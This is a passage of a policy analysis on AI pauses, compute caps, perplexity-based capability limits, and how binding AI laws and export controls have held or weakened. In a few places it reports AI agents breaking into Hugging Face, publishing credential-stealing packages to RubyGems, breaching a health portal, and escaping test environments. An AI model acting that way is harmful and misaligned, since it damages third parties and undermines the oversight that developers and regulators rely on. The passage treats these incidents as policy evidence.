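A pause might slow these gains, because researchers need time, money and chips to make them. Suppose a ban cut research by 90% and efficiency gains slowed in proportion. Efficiency would then improve by about 12% a year, and to offset this, a 10^25 limit would have to fall only to about 7 × 10^24 after three years. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, since the remaining researchers would concentrate on the most promising ideas. Some important innovations also have different effects in large and small training runs, so a cap on size might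 prevent developers from getting their full benefit.

A compute cap that left research legal could give companies a stronger reason to look for better methods, because they could no longer gain an advantage by buying more chips. This is the best argument for combining a compute cap with research restrictions, although the restrictions are much harder to enforce than the cap.

### A model of how long an agreement could last

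A pause may become harder to sustain over time even if nobody improves their methods, because countries keep building chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to a 36-month pause, though either could secretly resume training. One country is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the later the trailing country starts cheating, the faster it catches up.

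Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. He then works out how much monitoring the agreement needs.

1. A country considering cheating compares a certain 2.5 with a gamble. It gets 3.2 if the other country finds out too late, and 1.0 if the other finds out in time and starts racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%.
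2. If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of doing so within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383 ÷ w. Halving the available time therefore doubles the monitoring needed.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. Neither will pay more than it gains from cooperating instead of racing, which is 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056.
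4. Both conditions hold only if w is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

At the start of a pause, the leader has 12 months to discover cheating and respond. That falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. It drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on, enough monitoring to prevent cheating would burden each country more than cooperation would benefit it.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can work |
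|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Both have equal compute, but one is still six months behind | Never works |

Gan warns that his dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last, so the 18.9 months should not be read as a forecast. He chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself and took other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The study is a single-author working paper. Gan used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and he says he checked the results.

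The model makes the especially doubtful assumption that the slower country's cheating is decisive once it overtakes the frozen leader. But in Gan's own simulation, a leader that does nothing until the pause ends on schedule still finishes first, because the slower country can no longer copy the leader after overtaking it. Cheating is then worth the assumed 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack. The model also requires only enough monitoring to make cheating a bad bet. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, far too often for anyone who thinks one success could be fatal.

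The general result is more useful than the date. The agreement could be getting weaker even if inspectors confirmed every month that neither country's best model had improved. This is because compute keeps growing, so a treaty that also limited chip production would slow or stop the weakening Gan describes. MIRI's drafters considered going further and decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and accepted that this would leave less time to stop a country that cheated.

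### Would a pause store up a later jump?

The growing stock of chips also supports a general objection to pauses, often called the overhang argument. If chips and methods improve while training stops, developers could suddenly make up the lost progress when the pause ends. With compute doubling every six months, they would have 64 times as much after three years. If efficiency also tripled every year, that would be equivalent to having 1,728 (64 × 27) times as much compute as before the pause.

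This jump would be dangerous because developers might skip the intermediate models they would otherwise have learned from. But it would not normally take AI further than it would have gone without a pause, since developers would have used the new chips and methods as they arrived. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models, although demand for existing AI products might keep sales high.

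In Gan's model, a pause reduces the danger even though extra compute builds up during it (an "overhang"). The chance of catastrophe is 80% if the two countries race, but 7% if both first pause for two years and continue safety research. However, he assumes that a year of safety research cuts later danger by almost two-thirds, which nobody has measured. He also assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the slower country's AI remains dangerous after that, the pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 79%. The simulation therefore shows that an overhang doesn't have to cancel the benefit of a pause, but not that a real pause would be worthwhile.

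The size of the jump depends on what a pause covers and how it ends. A pause on training alone allows the full 1,728-fold increase in the example, one that also stops research allows a 64-fold increase, and one that freezes chip production as well allows hardly any. Governments could lift the cap gradually. If they let it rise fourfold each year, developers would need three years to reach 64 times as much compute. But governments would have to resist companies that already owned the chips and wanted to use them immediately.

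### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

A limit on capability, unlike a limit on compute, would not have to be lowered whenever training became more efficient. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and pass each successive threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI says such monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

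OpenAI favours perplexity as its main measure, along with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose a model gives the next three tokens in a text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, with the minus signs removed, are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity, and a lower number means better predictions.

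OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay Pachocki published on 22 November, gives the company's own scores as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37% and GPT-4 about 40%. Pachocki reports that major new abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared in models that scored below 0.8. He wants developers to agree not to go below a certain score until they can monitor and understand their models well enough.

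Perplexity has two advantages over compute as the basis for a cap. A more efficient training method improves the score even if the developer uses no extra chips, so the gains that weaken a compute cap would count towards a perplexity cap. Developers could also stop a run as it approached the limit, because they can measure perplexity during training, whereas most tests of what a model can do have to wait until later.

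But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, because it measures the product of pretraining and not later improvements, such as teaching a model to reason through a problem before answering. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier, but scored little better. A cap set slightly beyond GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly three years of progress.

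Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the word "verification" a probability of 25%. One treats it as a single token and scores 1.39. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 50%, and scores 0.69, because the score is an average per token. The second model looks twice as good, although both predicted the word equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead, which would give both models the same score.

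That would not remove the effect of each company's training data. OpenAI measured its scores on a stored sample of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Models trained mostly on novels would do badly on this test, even if they were just as intelligent. Microsoft could report a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, only because it uses OpenAI's way of dividing text and OpenAI let it use the same sample. A shared test would need text that no company had trained on, and an independent body to keep it secret.

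According to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki acknowledges most of these problems and adds another. No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, a small improvement in the score will correspond to a larger gain in ability, so regulators would have to set the limits closer and closer together without knowing how close. It is also unclear how anyone would turn a score for predicting code into a limit on intelligence "relative to people", as OpenAI intends.

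Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Checking would be difficult even with a good measure, because a company could submit an older model and hide its best one. The secure hardware in Scher and Thiergart's survey could confirm that a company was testing the same model it sold to customers. But to find an unreleased model, inspectors would still need to know what all the company's chips had been doing.

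## Have legal restrictions on AI held better than voluntary ones?

Binding restrictions on AI have mostly been harder to drop than isolation was, but governments have postponed, narrowed or repealed several of them. This evidence comes from laws that restrict other things, because no existing law caps model capability or orders developers to pause. OpenAI's proposed capability limits would be no more binding than a company pledge unless a law enforced them.

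### Europe's bans and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour and guessing employees' emotions at work. Duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For breaking a ban, regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For breaching the duties on general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

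No regulator appears to have announced a fine or corrective order under the EU AI Act. This means little so far for general-purpose models, because the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on them only since August 2026. Regulators have been able to punish breaches of the Act's bans for a year longer, but national authorities do most of this enforcement, and many governments missed the deadline for appointing them. There may also have been few breaches, since few companies depended on the banned practices.

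The most expensive duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked for a two-year delay. A Commission spokesman ruled one out, but in November the Commission proposed a delay. The resulting amendment, in July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

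The Commission said, correctly, that the technical standards companies would have to follow weren't ready. But companies had also complained that the Act would make it harder for them to compete with foreign rivals, and a delay helped them whatever the reason for it.

The same amendment banned, from December 2026, AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made large numbers of such images around the start of the year. As the erosion argument predicts, legislators relaxed rules that would have cost many companies money, and the bans they added would cost most companies nothing. But the law still sets dates for the high-risk duties, and postponing them again would take another amendment.

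### An attack that a company might not have had to report

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI told the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, though it may not have been required to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that developers of the most powerful models must report any "serious incident", but that legislators defined the term for finished products and never adapted it to models. An incident counts if it leads to death or serious injury, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents hadn't damaged any.

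Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches also count. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the code of practice that says much the same is voluntary.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale on 9 July, also took part, and LawAI thinks its involvement is the more natural reason for the report. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

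In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a library of code for programmers, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The AI Office can't investigate incidents it doesn't know about, even if it could impose large fines for them. By contrast, American laboratories that work with dangerous microbes have to report even a spill that makes nobody ill.

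Older laws have sometimes worked faster. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and brought it back four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. This is one of the few times a government has halted a leading AI product. But the order applied only in Italy, and OpenAI could keep training models.

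### Chips for China

American export controls come closest to a legal limit on compute, although they limit only what foreigners can buy. They can be applied at a chokepoint, since Nvidia designs most of the chips that Chinese developers want.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exports of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China need a licence | Tighter |
| October 2023 | The rule extends to the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
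| December 2024 | New limits on high-bandwidth memory and chip-making equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | President Biden's "diffusion rule" sets chip quotas for most countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Exports of the H20 to China need a licence | Tighter |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops the diffusion rule just before companies have to comply | Looser |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales may resume if the government gets 15% of the revenue | Looser |
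| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to China if the government gets 25% | Looser |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins to consider H200 licences case by case | Looser |

Nvidia obeyed the rules by designing chips that they didn't cover. The 2022 rule covered chips that combined fast calculation with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which had slower links. When the government banned those too, Nvidia made the H20, which has fast memory but calculates at about 15% of the H100's speed. A training run that needs 32,500 H100s would need roughly 217,000 H20s.

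In January 2026 the American government was ready to license the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. It was therefore at least as powerful as the chips the government had stopped Nvidia from selling to China in 2022. The conditions included independent tests and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold in the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits, so supporters of the change could argue that America was keeping its lead. But the government now had a financial interest in sales it had once considered too dangerous to allow. China's government reportedly discouraged its companies from buying the H20 and then the H200, because it wanted them to use Chinese chips.

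Smugglers weakened the controls too. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a very uncertain median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 had been H100s in one place, they could have handled four training runs of the size above at once. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some relabelled with an invented company's name. The same day, President Trump announced that H200s could be sold to China legally.

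The effect of export controls on Chinese developers is disputed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, which were legal to export until October 2023, and its engineers wrote software to cope with the slow links between chips. This supports the concern that limits on compute push developers towards more efficient methods. Yet DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The best Chinese models were still only months behind American ones in 2026. The controls might have kept them from drawing level or might have made little difference, and there is no comparable case without controls to show which.

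### What American states require

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report the most serious incidents. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

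SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, but it lets the company change them if it publishes the new version with an explanation within 30 days. The law had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and nothing in the law required the company to keep that promise. SB 53 discourages companies from secretly breaking a pledge but does almost nothing to discourage them from openly dropping it.

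The law's reporting duty is also narrow. According to LawAI, developers must report three of the four kinds of incident only if they cause physical harm. For example, they must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. The widest category, catastrophic risk, starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers will often not have to report an agent that escapes its test environment and attacks another company. After the attack on Hugging Face, the governor issued an executive order asking state officials to recommend a better definition. LawAI wants developers to report any escape from their controls, even if it does no harm.

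California and New York both considered stronger rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature approved a similar prohibition in its first version of the RAISE Act, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and cut the fines. The rules that remain in both states mostly require developers to document information and report it to the government.

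Illinois has a third law, SB 315. In June 2026, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* called it relatively strong and reported that Anthropic supported it and that OpenAI wanted Congress to build on state measures like it. This support suggests that the companies the law is meant to restrain find it acceptable. They might also prefer one tolerable law to fifty different state laws.

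The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against an attempt to stop states from regulating AI, as Senator Mark Warner recalled in a statement republished by Capitol Releases. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that threatened to withhold federal money from states over their AI laws. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) describes a bill to cancel the order. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the plan would make the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois a federal matter. The federal rules could be stronger or weaker than those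 state laws.

### The White House accord and the bill blocked the same day

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
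3. An external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The voluntary AI safety accord has no penalties, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found no enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so each company can hire its own auditor. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon were at the White House the day it was signed but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

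Officials and the six companies agreed on deadlines for the accord at a meeting on 3 December. CNA reports that by 31 December the companies are to hire an auditor, form the internal team and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have held the board committee's first review. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but a company that misses one faces only embarrassment. None has passed yet, so the accord has no record of compliance to compare with that of the laws.

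On the day of the signing, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would mandate reviews of advanced AI. He sought unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. Warner's office said Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Senator Rand Paul had blocked a bill by his fellow Republican John Kennedy in the same way. Kennedy's bill would have required an emergency off switch in every advanced model sold in America. Paul feared it would cover search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

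One objection doesn't show what most senators think, but other evidence points the same way. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that talks between the parties on a broader bill had stalled by the end of September. The senators had been discussing whether to require developers to take reasonable care and let the government block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge those decisions in court. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, said even an approved bill was unlikely to become law because the president had suggested he wouldn't sign it. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reported that on the day of the accord he promised he would "never stifle" the technology and told reporters that the companies had agreed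 on "self-regulation".

### A company punished for its own restriction

Governments can also use the law against voluntary restraint. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted a contract that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March the department declared the company a "supply chain risk", ordered Anthropic's products removed from its own systems within 180 days, and barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

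Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California concluded that the government had retaliated against the company for its criticism. An appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under a different law, although the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble. LawAI argues that Congress wrote that law to stop spies and saboteurs, and that the majority's reading could cover almost any product decision a supplier makes. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

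Developers lost nothing by dropping isolation, but in this case the government made it expensive to keep a restriction. Anthropic kept it anyway and lost business. The case also complicates the campaigners' plan to take such decisions away from companies, because the authority that would make them instead may want fewer restrictions than the company does.

### How a law weakens

A developer can end a voluntary default with an engineering decision that nobody outside the company notices. Legal restrictions on AI have weakened in more ways, usually in public.

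| Restriction | How it weakened | How long it had applied | What the change took |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Delay | Not yet in force | About eight months of EU negotiations |
| New York's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Removal | Not yet in force | A deal between governor and legislature |
| American ban on selling H100-class chips to China | Exemption for the H200 | Just over three years | A change of rule by one department |
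| Licence requirement for the H20 | Reversal | Three months | A decision by the administration |
| Biden's 2023 order on AI | Repeal | Just under 15 months | One signature |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Withdrawal | Under two and a half years | A new version of a company policy |

Biden's order required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and share their safety test results. President Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office (Business Standard, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026). The order was legally binding on companies, but that didn't protect it from the next president, and it lasted less time than Anthropic's voluntary promise.

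The slower process does seem to help protect restrictions when a legislature has to act. The attempt to override state laws became public, drew opposition from governors and campaigners in both parties, and failed in a nearly unanimous vote. In Europe, companies that had asked for a two-year delay got 16 months for most duties on high-risk AI and 12 months for those on AI inside regulated products, and the same amendment added new bans. Executive decisions gave opponents far less time, and the H20 chip went from forbidden to permitted in one summer.

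Delay, exemption and weak enforcement are also harder to notice than repeal. A rule can remain law while regulators fail to enforce it, as when the incidents a reporting duty was written for go unreported. Counting only repeals would therefore make legal restrictions on AI look more durable than they are.

### How much this says about a legal pause

Most of these laws require far less than a pause would. Writing a safety plan costs a company with billions in revenue almost nothing, so the survival of SB 53 is weak evidence about whether a law that stopped the company's next model would survive. Legislators and governors had already removed the most restrictive proposals, so the remaining laws are an unrepresentative sample. They support the sceptics on what governments will pass, but they are weaker evidence about which laws would last.

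The chip controls are a closer comparison because they cost Nvidia, a powerful American company, billions of dollars in sales. They stayed near their original strength for more than three years, much longer than any company's pause, before the government made its largest exception. But they were easier to defend politically than a pause would be, because they held back a rival country. A pause would also hold back American developers, who would presumably lobby at least as hard as Nvidia did.

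When the EU postponed its high-risk duties, no other government had a reason to retaliate. But if the United States postponed its part of a treaty to pause jointly, China would be free to resume training. That risk might make both governments more careful about granting exceptions, or the first exception might end the agreement.

The repeal of Biden's order should somewhat lower a forecast that a binding AI restriction will hold. Suppose, as before, that the forecast starts at 30%. New presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders, so the repeal was fairly likely in any case. Say its probability was 50% if binding restrictions generally hold and 70% if they don't. The forecast then falls to about 23%, compared with 11% in the earlier example of a legislature that repealed its own law. These probabilities are guesses, but the repeal of an order should lower the forecast less, because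 an order can end when one person changes their mind or loses an election.

Two American proposals would provide a more direct test. The bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September would ban superintelligence outright. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). That clause would not let the secretary act on a danger he or she thought serious but not imminent. The text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), already contains exemptions, including one for lawful activity by the federal government. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote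 in December.
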